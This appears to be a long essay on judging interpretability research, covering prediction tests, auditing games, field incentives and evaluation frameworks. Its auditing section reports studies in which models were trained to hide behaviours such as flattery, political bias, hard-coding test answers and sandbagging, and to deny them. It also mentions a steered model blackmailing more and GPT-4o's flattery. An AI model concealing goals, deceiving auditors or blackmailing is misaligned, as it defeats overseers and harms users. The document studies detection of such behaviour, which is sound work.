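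A correct prediction can give a false impression of understanding. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, recall that in the 1690s someone asked Isaac Newton which of three outcomes with dice was the most probable. He calculated the right answer, but his verbal explanation of it was wrong and would have led to wrong answers in slightly different versions of the problem. Checking his answer to the original question would not have revealed the error.

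Shiffrin and colleagues think that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do. They give examples but do not measure how common the illusion is. Heck is less worried in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (2026), because he thinks scientists who expect to find their theories wrong will treat every explanation as provisional. He recommends preregistration, in which researchers publish their predictions and planned analysis before they collect the data. This would also help researchers who study features, because they couldn't rely on hindsight if they had to write down in advance which passages will activate a feature.

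### Testing an explanation by the forecasts people make

The forward simulation test in interpretability is a close counterpart to Rozenblit and Keil's question about the mechanism. In this test, a person reads an explanation of a model and then predicts the model's answers. A good test needs a comparison group, because people can also learn to predict a model from examples. Suppose people who have seen 20 of a model's answers predict 80% of new ones correctly, and people who have also read an explanation predict 81%. The second group may feel much better informed, but the explanation has barely improved their predictions.

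The choice of test cases matters just as much. The network from earlier sections adds two numbers but never outputs more than 180. Someone who knows about the limit will predict its output correctly for every pair, but someone who thinks it only adds will still be right for 98.29% of random pairs. With a few dozen random pairs, an experimenter would probably see no difference between the two people. If she used only pairs that sum to more than 180, the person who didn't know about the limit would get every answer wrong. She can choose those pairs because she knows how the network works. For a chatbot, she would have to guess where a plausible explanation is likely to fail, or test many cases.

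### Audits with a planted answer

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. The organisers know the answer, so they can check whether the auditors' explanation is correct or only convincing.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a game of this kind in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was scored, then to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams of auditors discovered the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This is some of the best evidence that people can find out something true and important about a model trained to hide it, but it comes from one model and four teams. In another audit from 2025, auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately did badly on tests.

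Auditing games with human players are hard to repeat, because auditors who have learned the answer can't play again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and built 56 models for it to investigate, covering 14 behaviours. One behaviour is flattering every user, another is subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, and a third is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. The team trained each behaviour into models in two ways, using either conversations that displayed it or 40,000 documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, one of which also penalised confessions directly.

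The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and usually had one extra tool. It then submitted ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The team ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuations of raw text, from many varied prompts | 58.0% |
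| Messages the model wrote in the user's place, from many varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuations of answers begun for the model, from many varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not look inside the model. Their advantage came from a helper model that wrote varied prompts. When the auditor had to write its own prompts, it did no better than with ordinary chat. In one case, the model that favoured Anthropic researchers wrote messages in the user's place, and the users it invented claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditor followed this up and found the favouritism in 29 of 32 runs across two versions of the model. None of the tools that read or change activations helped with that behaviour.

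Interpretability tools helped with some models. The auditor noticed one model's scepticism about AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, but in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to regulation and criticism of government. A tool that describes activations in words raised the count to 14. Across all the models, though, autoencoders added little.

Several of the failures began with accurate evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is very close to the right subject, but the auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty, by contrast, often led them to admit to faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted effort on these false leads.

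An auditor can therefore reach the wrong conclusion even when a feature label is accurate, and an apparent confession can be false. Part of the problem may be that Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect tool design to matter less as auditors become more capable.

A successful audit also shows less than a full explanation would. An auditor who discovers that a model flatters people may not know which parts of the network produce the flattery. Since the auditor had ten guesses, it could succeed without knowing which one was right. Someone using the same auditor on a real model would also want to know how often it reports hidden behaviour in models that have none.

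### From planted answers to unknown ones

The results of these audits depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviours from documents and had the milder training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned the same 14 behaviours from conversations and had been penalised for confessing.

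The value of a tool also varied between groups. The interpretability tools raised the auditor's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the easiest group, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on both groups with the stricter training. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. A lab that had tested its tools only on the easiest models would have been far too confident in them.

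Models with planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to study. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. A fault that developed gradually throughout training might leave no such trace. But auditors can confirm many discoveries in a real model without an answer key, so they don't always have to extrapolate from planted faults. An auditor who suspects that a model flatters people, for example, can test it on new conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues note that checking a hypothesis is much easier than thinking of the right one.

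Researchers can't use planted faults to confirm that an audit has missed nothing. Suppose a lab plants ten faults in a model, and its auditors find eight of them along with four faults that nobody planted. If natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the auditors have found about 80% of them, so there are probably five in all and one is still missing. If natural faults are only half as easy to find, the auditors have found about 40% of them, so there are probably ten and six are still missing. The lab can't tell from the audit alone which estimate is right. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend trying tools on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which of them future models will most resemble.

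## Whether the field should fix its objective: institutional costs and the case for curiosity

Reviewers, funders and students also have to judge explanations of networks, usually in much less time than an auditor has. A reviewer might spend an afternoon on a paper about a circuit. One who thinks understanding means predicting interventions will look for experiments that swap activations. One who wants a complete account will ask what the circuit leaves out, and one who cares about usefulness will ask whether a better prompt would have done the same job. A fourth may be content with a surprising result. All four can be careful and honest, but the paper's chances depend on which of them the editor picks.

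### What reviewers and funders have to go on

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad and colleagues blame the field's incentives for much of its limited practical effect. They say that interpretability papers can get published for a new method alone, without showing that it is useful, while reviewers may dismiss a useful application as "merely engineering". They add that the field has no agreed benchmark that a new method must beat. They argue from experience and don't compare acceptance rates for methods papers and application papers.

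They report that 21.8% of submissions to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability had at least one reviewer who flagged the work as insufficiently actionable. The share might be higher elsewhere, since people who submit to a workshop with "actionable" in its name presumably think their work qualifies. The figure also doesn't show whether the reviewers agreed with each other. Suppose three people read each paper. If they shared a standard and always agreed, each of them flagged 21.8% of the papers. If they had no shared standard and flagged papers independently, each flagged only about 8%, since $1-0.92^3\approx 0.22$. Measuring the problem directly would require counting how often reviewers of the same paper disagree, and comparing this with a field that has an agreed score.

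Funders have a similar difficulty. A charity might receive three proposals: one to find smaller circuits that recover more of a model's behaviour, one to label every neuron in a model, and one to catch more of a model's lies. It would have no common unit for comparing them, whereas DARPA could rank translation teams by their error rates under the common task framework. Some interpretability money plausibly goes to the wrong projects as a result, but nobody in this debate has measured how much.

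Negative results are also harder to recognise without a fixed objective. A translation team whose error rate goes up knows its idea has failed. But when a sparse autoencoder does worse than a simple probe at detecting harmful requests, its supporters can reply that its real purpose is to find features nobody was looking for. They may well be right, and some evidence supports them. Still, if they can choose the purpose after seeing the result, they never have to give up the method. Google DeepMind's team changed its mind about autoencoders only after trying them on outside tasks. This example of a popular method surviving for lack of a test is well documented, but it is only one case.

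### A word with four meanings

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe a related problem with the field's vocabulary. They distinguish four uses of "mechanistic interpretability". In the narrow technical sense, it means explaining a network through its internal causes. In the broad technical sense, it covers any research that describes a network's internals. Some people use the term only for work by members of a particular community, and others use it for all interpretability research.

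Suppose a linguist trains a probe to read from a model's activations whether the subject of a sentence is plural, and does no interventions. Her study is mechanistic in the broad technical sense but not in the narrow one. It counts under the third usage if she came into the field through the mechanistic community, and under the fourth regardless of her background. A funder who announces grants for mechanistic interpretability could receive proposals based on any of these four usages.

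Some researchers want a stricter definition that requires an explanation to trace the whole causal path from input to output. This would exclude one of the field's best-known findings, the induction head. Given the text "ABABA", a language model can predict "B" because some of its attention heads attend to whatever followed an earlier "A". To meet the stricter standard, researchers would also have to explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it turns the heads' output into an answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a similar condition to separate mechanistic interpretability from neighbouring approaches. Google DeepMind's team prefers a much looser definition, the use of a model's internals to understand or explain its behaviour. Even so, the team does not count the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as mechanistic interpretability, because that work used the internals mainly for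 control.

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the confusion over the term "mechanistic interpretability" began as a historical accident. Olah coined the term in 2020 to distinguish circuits from saliency maps, then the usual way to interpret image classifiers. In 2021 his group turned to language models, which computational linguists had been analysing for about five years and had held their own workshop on since 2018. Many of the newcomers came from outside the field, often because they worried about the dangers of AI, and until mid-2023 they mostly shared their results on blogs, forums and chat servers. Linguists complained on social media that the newcomers kept reinventing their methods. For example, Nanda's 2022 guide to the field classified a technique for swapping activations as mechanistic, but credited it to a paper on editing facts in a model that the guide classified as non-mechanistic.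 Other researchers had used the technique on neural networks two years earlier.

Some of the lessons newcomers missed were about evaluation. By 2019, linguists had found that many probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, and they started to design better controls. Heap and colleagues reported a similar result in 2025, finding that autoencoders produce readable features in random networks. The lesson was not entirely lost, since Bricken and colleagues had compared their autoencoder with a random control in 2023. Saphra and Wiegreffe draw on papers, social media posts and their own knowledge of both communities. Some work was duplicated, but they don't count how many studies repeated earlier ones, so the extent is unknown.

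Saphra and Wiegreffe also argue that funding and student interest attract people to the label "mechanistic", and they think this is why linguists increasingly use it for their own work. Charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money, have given millions of dollars to mechanistic work, and a Cornell professor observed that such work was what most excited people before they started a PhD. However, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that academics have not broadly adopted the term. Counting how often the word appears in papers from each community could settle this.

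An agreed objective might not have prevented the split, because two groups can share a goal and still not read each other's work, but it would have helped them argue. *Unboxing the Black Box* recounts that linguists accused the newcomers of ignoring established practice, and the newcomers replied that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight. With a shared test of depth, the two groups could have compared both kinds of explanation on the same model.

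### How much other researchers use interpretability

*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam et al., 2024) provides the best measurements of the field's influence. It analyzes a network of 185,384 papers, made up of those from the two leading conferences on language processing between 2018 and 2023, the papers they cited, and the papers that cited them. It also surveys 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. It counts any research that tries to deepen understanding of how language systems behave or work inside, so its results cover much more than mechanistic interpretability.

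Most citations of interpretability papers came from outside the subfield. Mosbach and colleagues also found that a randomly chosen interpretability paper from the 2023 conferences has a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a randomly chosen machine translation paper. This is some evidence against the view that a field needs a fixed target to be influential, since translation researchers have had agreed scores for decades. It may also just mean that citations are a poor measure of progress, since a researcher can cite a paper for its vivid way of picturing a network without relying on its results.

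The survey suggests that the influence goes beyond citations.

| How interpretability affects respondents' work | Those who work on interpretability | Those who don't |
|---|---|---|
| Gives them research ideas | 91% | 60% |
| Changes their picture of what models can and can't do | 77% | 65% |
| Helps them explain their own results | 64% | 59% |

Most respondents thought progress in language processing over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability, but still possible. Those who worked on interpretability gave it less credit than other respondents did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that these researchers may judge its contribution more accurately, but also that they may have the average paper in mind while others think of the famous ones.

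The effect on the most prominent work is weaker. Mosbach and colleagues looked at the 50 most cited papers outside interpretability and used automatic labels from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for papers, to identify influential citations. By these labels, interpretability papers had strongly influenced 22 of the 50. But the ten most cited interpretability papers had strongly influenced hundreds of papers in other subfields, and over 33% of those papers proposed new methods, including ways to reduce bias.

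Orgad and colleagues cite this study as evidence that interpretability's influence is mostly conceptual and seldom changes how people train or design models. Mosbach and colleagues call their own findings very positive. The two groups differ mainly in emphasis. Researchers who study bias and reasoning seem to have benefited a good deal from interpretability, while the people who build large language models have benefited less. In the survey, 31% of respondents thought interpretability unimportant for engineering those models.

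The study is limited because it leaves out blogs, forums and the general machine learning conferences, where much mechanistic work appears. Its respondents were also volunteers, and 41.3% of them were PhD students.

When Mosbach and colleagues asked what was missing from the field, 25% of the answers mentioned a unified understanding or the big picture. The next most common complaints were that the work was not useful, did not improve models and did not lead to action. In 10% of the answers, people said the field had no consensus on reliable methods, which made it unclear how to evaluate the work. This comes closest to measuring the reviewers' problem, though it only records opinions.

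None of these figures isolates the effect of an undefined goal. The papers that criticize it also have authors in common. Mosbach, Saphra and Wiegreffe all co-wrote *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among researchers who had not worked together.

### What a fixed target would have excluded

Supporters of the fourth view accept many of these drawbacks but think that fixing the target too early would do more harm, because the rules would exclude discoveries that nobody has thought of yet. Suppose that in 2018, when most people interpreting image classifiers were making saliency maps, the main conferences had agreed to judge all interpretability work by how well it highlighted the right pixels. Olah's group would have scored nothing for finding neurons that detect curves and wheels. The field would have had a clear score but would probably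 have missed circuits. Reconstruction accuracy would have been no safer as a target for work on autoencoders in 2023.

Google DeepMind's post tells researchers to work out how a project will help, whether it will do so within about ten years, and where they have an advantage. In a comment on the post, a researcher whom other commenters call Richard argues that this reasoning steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. He asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before they had developed those theories, and considering only plans that would work within ten years.

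He is surely right that neither could have done it. But Newton and Darwin are famous because they succeeded, so we can't infer from their cases how often curiosity leads to success. Newton also spent years on alchemy, apparently with just as much curiosity, and it came to nothing. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from more modest, incremental work. A third was reluctant to encourage curiosity because it had also driven much of the AI progress that now worries people.

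Richard replied to this last point that early AI researchers were trying to understand thinking, and that the rise of deep learning put this work on hold while the field pursued results that were easier to measure. If so, agreed scores helped to produce the networks that interpretability researchers are now struggling to explain. He admitted that it is easy to make history fit a theory like this. The story also shows that agreed scores work well when people want better performance, since the AI researchers did get it.

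Newton and Darwin matter for interpretability because a test of understanding based on prediction would have favored Newton's theory over Darwin's. Newton's theory gave predictions that astronomers could check, so it would have passed long before anyone found a use for it. Darwin worked on his theory for about twenty years before he published, and much of his evidence was that it explained what naturalists had already seen. A reviewer who demanded successful predictions might have rejected his work.

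### Galileo and the ships

David Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) answers Google DeepMind's post with a story about the telescope. In 1600 the craftsmen of Murano, near Venice, were grinding lenses for spectacles, which Bau considers one of the most important inventions in history. In 1608 a Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on a spyglass. Galileo heard about it in June 1609, built his own and soon increased its magnification from three times to twenty. From a bell tower he showed the Venetian Senate ships fifty miles away, hours before they were visible to the naked eye, and the senators doubled his salary. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, where it had no practical use, and saw craters on the moon and the moons of Jupiter.

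Bau compares the spectacles to pragmatic interpretability, and he doesn't want people to stop doing that work. He divides his own lab's research into three kinds: catching models that deceive, helping people learn from AI, and studying what thinking is. He ranks the second as the most important. But he thinks AI has given scientists their first example of rational thought outside humans, one they can take apart, and that they should study it even if they have no practical reason to.

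A reader named Davi objected that the story made Galileo look idle. Davi wrote that Galileo had long wrestled with the deepest scientific questions of his time and turned to the sky in the hope of helping to answer them. Bau agreed and added a passage about Copernicus, who had proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun. He also said he did not mean to recommend spending all one's days on "idle random musings".

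After this concession, the example supports a narrower claim than the one Bau started with. Galileo had no practical aim, but he had a question, and the moons of Jupiter were relevant to it because they showed that some bodies circle something other than the Earth. A funder who paid only for seeing ships would have stopped him, while one who asked him to name a question and say what would count as evidence might not have.

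The example of the ships also supports the other side. A senator who doubted the telescope could note what it showed him and check that against the ship when it arrived a few hours later. So by the time Galileo pointed his telescope at Jupiter, people had already tested it on objects they knew. Interpretability researchers do much the same when they try a method on a network with a planted fault before using it on a real network.

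Without such a check, Galileo's curiosity led him to an observation but not to the correct explanation. He saw something odd on either side of Saturn and took it for two companion bodies. Christiaan Huygens explained it as a ring nearly fifty years later. The observation was still worth having, and nobody would have made it if they had needed to explain it within a year.

### Potts's replies to sceptics

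In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025), Chris Potts also wants the field to stay "creative, chaotic". He is reluctant to dismiss any area because he has seen several, including neural networks, go from obscure to central. He answers the common objections one at a time.

Some engineers say analysis is overrated and results matter more. Potts compares them to epidemiologists who say they can do without genetics. Others say interpretability has not improved any models. Potts replies that in 2013 two researchers used a new interpretability method to find an image classifier that outperformed all others at the time, and that the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for an alternative to the transformer. A third objection is the "bitter lesson", the observation that simple systems with more computing power eventually outperform carefully designed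 ones. Potts answers that interpretability can help simple systems scale. For example, researchers who studied how transformers represent word order found better ways to encode it, which helped models handle much longer texts.

Induction heads are probably his best case. Researchers at Anthropic first described them in very small models while trying to understand how transformers work. The practical benefit came later, when other people were designing new kinds of network. A reviewer who asked in 2021 what the finding was good for would not have received a convincing answer. But anyone could immediately test the prediction that a model with such heads would continue "ABABA" with "B" and would do worse when a researcher disabled the heads.

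Some of Potts's other examples depend on a very wide definition of interpretability. He includes free-form, intuitive study of how networks learn, and concludes that there is very little room to deny that interpretability helps. That is true on his definition, but only because it covers nearly everything people do when they think about why a model works. Someone who doubts the value of circuits can therefore accept his conclusion. This is one of the problems with leaving the field undefined, and it affects the field's defenders as well as its critics.

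On safety, Potts concedes much more. He points to the time OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the training and the instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to analyse the model's circuits. Potts said he still had no success story to offer. If his own livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely mainly on people trying to make it misbehave, with interpretability as a serious long-term investment. Anthropic's later work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes closer to what he was looking for, although the tool that worked there was simple.

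His advice is also less chaotic than the phrase suggests. He wants deeper theory, as well as analyses of things people care about and more concrete improvements to models.

### Exploring first and testing at the end

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic works in a way that falls between the two sides, which Google DeepMind's post describes with Lindsey's help. The team takes an interesting question or a strange behaviour and tries everything, including features, probes and steering, until it works out what is going on. Afterwards, it often turns the result into an objective task. Lindsey finds such tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research, and he is wary of focusing on them too much.

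The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with curiosity about what would happen if the team steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. The model blackmailed people more. That result would have been a bad target, because a researcher who tried to get as much blackmail as possible would eventually find a steering direction that caused it, and would learn nothing about how the model behaves when nobody is testing it. The team could safely aim only at suppressing the model's awareness of being tested, and then had to accept whatever the model did.

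Another project, led by Christina Lu, started from the vague question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chatbot plays. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal. Eventually they noticed that the main direction of variation in their data seemed to correspond to being the Assistant. That suggested a task anyone could score, which was to hold the model high on this direction and test whether it flatters people less and resists jailbreaks without losing its abilities. The post accepts that the project might have gone nowhere if they had looked for such a task at the start.

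Google DeepMind's team nevertheless advises most people to limit their exploration. It recommends starting with something that resembles future systems in important ways, such as a current model that actually deceives people. Researchers should then set a fixed period for following their curiosity (the team aims for two weeks) and ideally agree to review it with someone outside the project. Every few days, they should stop and ask what the big idea is. At the end, they should look for an objective task that confirms what they think they have found. They may choose the task after the discovery, and it can be as simple as predicting what an intervention will do. If they can't find one, they may extend the period once, and should then move on.

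These rules are less restrictive than Richard's comment implies. Newton could have satisfied the last of them without predicting any use for his theory. The two-week limit is harder to defend with the team's own examples. Even with a two-week extension, it allows only four weeks, and the Assistant project ran for a month or two before it had a task. The post attributes the exception to Lindsey's team having unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is plenty to find. Both are probably true, but good judgement is hard to recognise except by its results.

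The advice to avoid toy models raises a similar problem. The team allows such projects but holds them to a higher standard, because small models may have quirks that larger ones lack. Yet researchers discovered induction heads through this kind of work.

Google DeepMind's team admits that undirected exploration might produce the most important insights and thinks some researchers should do it, though its members disagree about how much the field needs. They favor limits because they think too many people already do this work, which is what researchers enjoy most. Responding to Bau, Orgad and colleagues similarly say they want to keep track of usefulness without requiring it of every project. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much of the field's work should be exploratory, and the DeepMind post gives only impressions of how researchers currently divide their time.

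Some of Mosbach and colleagues' respondents would reject even this compromise, because they objected to measuring the field's effect on language processing at all. One wrote, "It's cool! That's enough for me." That is a good reason to study something, but a funder can't use it to choose between two projects that both interest researchers.

### What evidence would decide it

Famous discoveries can't settle the question, because they leave out the projects that failed. A better study would take a random sample of interpretability projects from, say, 2020 to 2023. Judges who did not know the outcomes would sort the original plans by whether they had a fixed task. Other judges would then assess what each project produced, including whether later researchers relied on it.

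The sample would have to be large, because a few exploratory projects may account for nearly all the value. Imagine 100 projects with fixed tasks, each worth 1 unit, and 100 exploratory ones, of which 98 are worth nothing and two are worth 60 each. The exploratory projects are worth more in total, 120 units against 100. But someone who examined only 20 of them would have about a 64% chance of missing both successes and concluding that exploration was useless. A study that compared typical projects would get the wrong answer at any sample size, because the typical exploratory project is worth nothing.

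The most useful fact for the narrower dispute about time limits would be how long successful exploratory projects took to produce their first prediction that anyone could check. If most took no more than a few weeks, a limit would do little harm. If many took as long as the Assistant project or longer, a strict limit would have ended them. Laboratories could find these times in their own records.

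Records can't show what abandoned projects would have produced, but a funder could estimate it by continuing some of them, chosen at random. Suppose 100 projects fail their two-week review and the funder pays for 20 to continue for another six months. If three of the 20 produce a result that passes an independent test, the best guess is that 15 of the 100 would have done so, though with so few projects the true number could easily be anywhere from about 3 to 38. The funder would then have to compare those results with what the same researchers could have done by starting something new.

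## Standards of success that a research project can adopt

Researchers can state in advance how their project should be judged, without waiting for the field to agree on an aim. Three recent proposals could help. Each applies several standards at once, which makes it harder to report only the good scores.

### Virtues of an explanation

Two research teams studied networks trained on the same mathematical task and proposed contradictory explanations of the mechanism, both of which seemed valid. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this case to ask how researchers should choose between competing explanations. Their conditions for a valid explanation don't settle the question, because a false explanation can also meet them. So they draw on four traditions in the philosophy of science to collect "explanatory virtues", properties they think make an explanation more likely to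 be true.

| Source | Virtues |
|---|---|
| Bayesian accounts | Accuracy, precision (ruling out many possible results), prior plausibility, descriptiveness, co-explanation, power, unification |
| Thomas Kuhn | Accuracy, consistency, unification, simplicity, fruitfulness (success on data that came later) |
| Karl Popper and David Deutsch | Falsifiability, being hard to vary |
| Hempel and Oppenheim | Appeal to general laws |

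Most of the virtues come with a formula. Co-explanation, for example, measures how much better an explanation $E$ accounts for several observations together than for each one alone:

$$\log_2\frac{P(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid E)}{P(x_1\mid E)\times\dots\times P(x_n\mid E)}$$

Suppose a model gets two history questions wrong. One researcher thinks the errors are unrelated and that each had a probability of 1/2, so the probability of both was 1/4 and the co-explanation is zero. Another thinks a single circuit handles both questions and fails half the time. On her account, each error still had a probability of 1/2, but the probability of both was also 1/2, so the co-explanation is 1 bit.

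An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would add more accuracy than complexity. "The sum or 180, whichever is smaller" is hard to vary as a description of the adding network's outputs, since changing 180 to 179 makes it wrong for 190 pairs. Cammarata's chains of related meanings look much easier to vary, because a researcher can always add another link.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the virtues to rate four methods. The crudest method sorts inputs into clusters and treats the network as if it did the same thing throughout each cluster. This is simple and testable but doesn't identify causes. Sparse autoencoders do well on accuracy and falsifiability, but their explanations are too easy to vary, because some active features hardly affect the output and researchers can always make the autoencoder wider. Circuit explanations are causal and falsifiable, but researchers usually explain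 circuits one at a time, with few general laws about which circuits to expect. They rate compact proofs, which test explanations from other methods, highest because these proofs directly reward accuracy and brevity.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also rate an explanation that records every step of the network's arithmetic on an input. They find that it has 7 of the 14 virtues in their rubric, including accuracy, precision and falsifiability. A reviewer who only counted virtues would therefore give half marks to something very like the perfect copy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi avoid this by treating simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important virtues, and they conclude that the record is a valid explanation but not a good one.

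The formulas are hard to use in practice. They require the probability of the data given the explanation, and a label such as "legal language" doesn't assign a probability to anything. Researchers also haven't agreed on how to measure simplicity, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge. Their rubric replaces the formulas with three grades, which is more practical, but two careful reviewers could still disagree.

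### Five dimensions to measure

Barez and colleagues consider the virtues framework largely conceptual and want concrete tests. They propose five dimensions, with several possible measures for each.

Attribution faithfulness applies to methods that score how much each part of a network matters. A researcher intervenes on the parts and checks how well the scores correlate with the measured effects. The correlation can be perfect even when the scores are far too small, as when the scores are 1, 2 and 3 and the effects are 10, 20 and 30. If the scores are meant to estimate the size of the effects, the researcher should also report their average error.

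Completeness is how much of a behaviour the proposed parts account for. One measure is coverage, the share of prompts on which intervening on those parts changes the behaviour by at least a chosen amount.

Stability means that a finding survives changes that shouldn't matter, such as a new random seed or a different wording of the prompt. If $s$ is the effect of the same intervention on different wordings of one prompt, its consistency is

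$$1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}.$$

Effects of 3 and 1 on two wordings give 0.8, while effects of 2 and −2 give zero.

Causal validity requires that the parts be necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and specific to it. To measure specificity, the researcher divides the effect on the target behaviour by the total effect on the target and control behaviours. Suppose silencing a part lowers a model's score for refusing harmful requests by 0.6, and its scores for arithmetic and translation by 0.1 each. The specificity is 0.6/0.8, or 75%. This figure depends on which controls the researcher tests, and would be 86% without translation.

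The last dimension, human interpretability, includes the forward simulation test from earlier sections. This test measures how much more often people correctly predict the model's output with the explanation than without it.

Barez and colleagues recommend specifying the model, behaviour and baselines first, then reporting all five dimensions along with any failures. They call the framework a starting point and acknowledge that other measures may suit some projects better, that thresholds such as the minimum effect for coverage may be arbitrary, and that results depend on the task. Testing everything may be impractical for large models, and studies with people are slow, expensive and subjective.

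They also say that strong methods should do well on all five, but few circuits would. They report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour. It makes more sense to use the framework to show where a result is weak than to require every result to do well on all five.

### The actionability checklist

The checklist in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* starts from the decision that someone will make. It has six steps for researchers:

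1. Define a specific problem that the work should eventually help to solve.
2. Identify who will use the findings.
3. Propose concrete actions that the findings make possible.
4. Carry out the action, where possible, and show its effects.
5. Test it in realistic settings, including large models and real data.
6. Check that it beats standard baselines such as prompting, works across models and settings, leaves other abilities intact, and gives its audience useful explanations.

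The second step is easy to neglect. A radiologist wants to know whether a diagnosis depends on medically relevant signs, and she may not be able to learn this from a list of important pixels. A developer who has to fix a fault gets little help from knowing that layers 7 and 9 interact.

Orgad and colleagues also want the test to match the action the research is meant to support. If a doctor will use an explanation, researchers should measure whether it improves her decisions, because earlier studies suggest that explanations don't reliably help. For regulators, researchers should test whether a method makes audits or other oversight feasible.

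The table compares standards from all three proposals. Several standards serve more than one view of the field's aim, so the table lists the view that each serves most directly.

| Standard | What it measures | View it serves | How work can pass and still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruitfulness | Success on data that came after the explanation | Correct predictions | The new data resemble the old, so a false explanation still works |
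| Simplicity | How short the explanation is | Correct predictions, because it excludes the copy | A short account leaves out a rare but dangerous behaviour |
| General laws | Whether the explanation uses principles that hold across networks | Curiosity-led science | The law holds only in the small networks people studied |
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether importance scores match the effects of interventions | Correct predictions | The scores are right for single parts but miss how parts interact |
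| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the explanation covers | A complete account | A high average hides the cases that matter |
| Stability | Whether the result survives irrelevant changes | All four | The same mistake recurs with every seed |
| Causal validity | Whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific | Correct predictions | The intervention puts the model in a state it never normally reaches |
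| Human interpretability | Whether people predict or repair the model better | Usefulness | The test omits the inputs on which the explanation fails |
| Actionability checklist | Whether the findings lead to better decisions | Usefulness | The action works for reasons nobody knows, then stops working |

### A worked example: names that a model recognises

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), the project on made-up answers mentioned earlier, claimed that language models represent internally whether they recognise an entity (a named person or thing).

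The main experiments used two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights, and were repeated on a Llama model. The dataset covered about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. The study excluded the rest.

For each autoencoder feature, they calculated a score on each of the four kinds of entity: the share of known entities that activated the feature minus the share of unknown ones that did. They then chose the feature with the highest minimum score, so a feature that scored 0.6 on all four kinds would beat one that scored 0.9 on three and 0.2 on cities. To find a feature for unknown entities, they reversed the subtraction. In Gemma 2 2B, the chosen "known" feature is active on the film title "12 Angry Men", and the "unknown" feature on "20 Angry Men".

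Ferrando and colleagues claim that these features show whether the model can recall facts about an entity, and that they affect whether the chat version of the model answers a question or refuses. They note that this may be specific to recalling facts, and that it doesn't imply other kinds of self-knowledge. That scope is clear, though a reader who saw only the word "self-knowledge" might expect more.

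The features might instead track whether a name is familiar. A model can have seen a name many times without learning much about its owner.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, shows how far the two can come apart. He tested four Polish language models on famous, obscure and invented names. Simple measures of how concentrated a model's activations were ranked a famous name above an invented one at least 95% of the time, even in the smallest model. But under strict marking, the smallest model answered reliably about none of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest about only 19. (More lenient marking raised these numbers to 6 and 33.)

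This is a preprint on different models, and it didn't examine Ferrando and colleagues' features, so it makes the rival explanation plausible without showing that it is true. It also shows that a model can carry such a signal without acting on it, since the Polish models refused only twice in 2,520 answers about athletes, a third of whom didn't exist.

Ferrando and colleagues discuss errors in their labels, such as a model guessing a fact correctly, but their main experiments don't separate knowledge from familiarity. The two explanations make different predictions about the "unknown" feature when fame and knowledge conflict:

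| Name | Model's answers | If the feature tracks missing knowledge | If it tracks unfamiliar names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | Right | Silent | Silent |
| Famous | Wrong | Active | Silent |
| Obscure | Right | Silent | Active |
| Obscure | Wrong | Active | Active |

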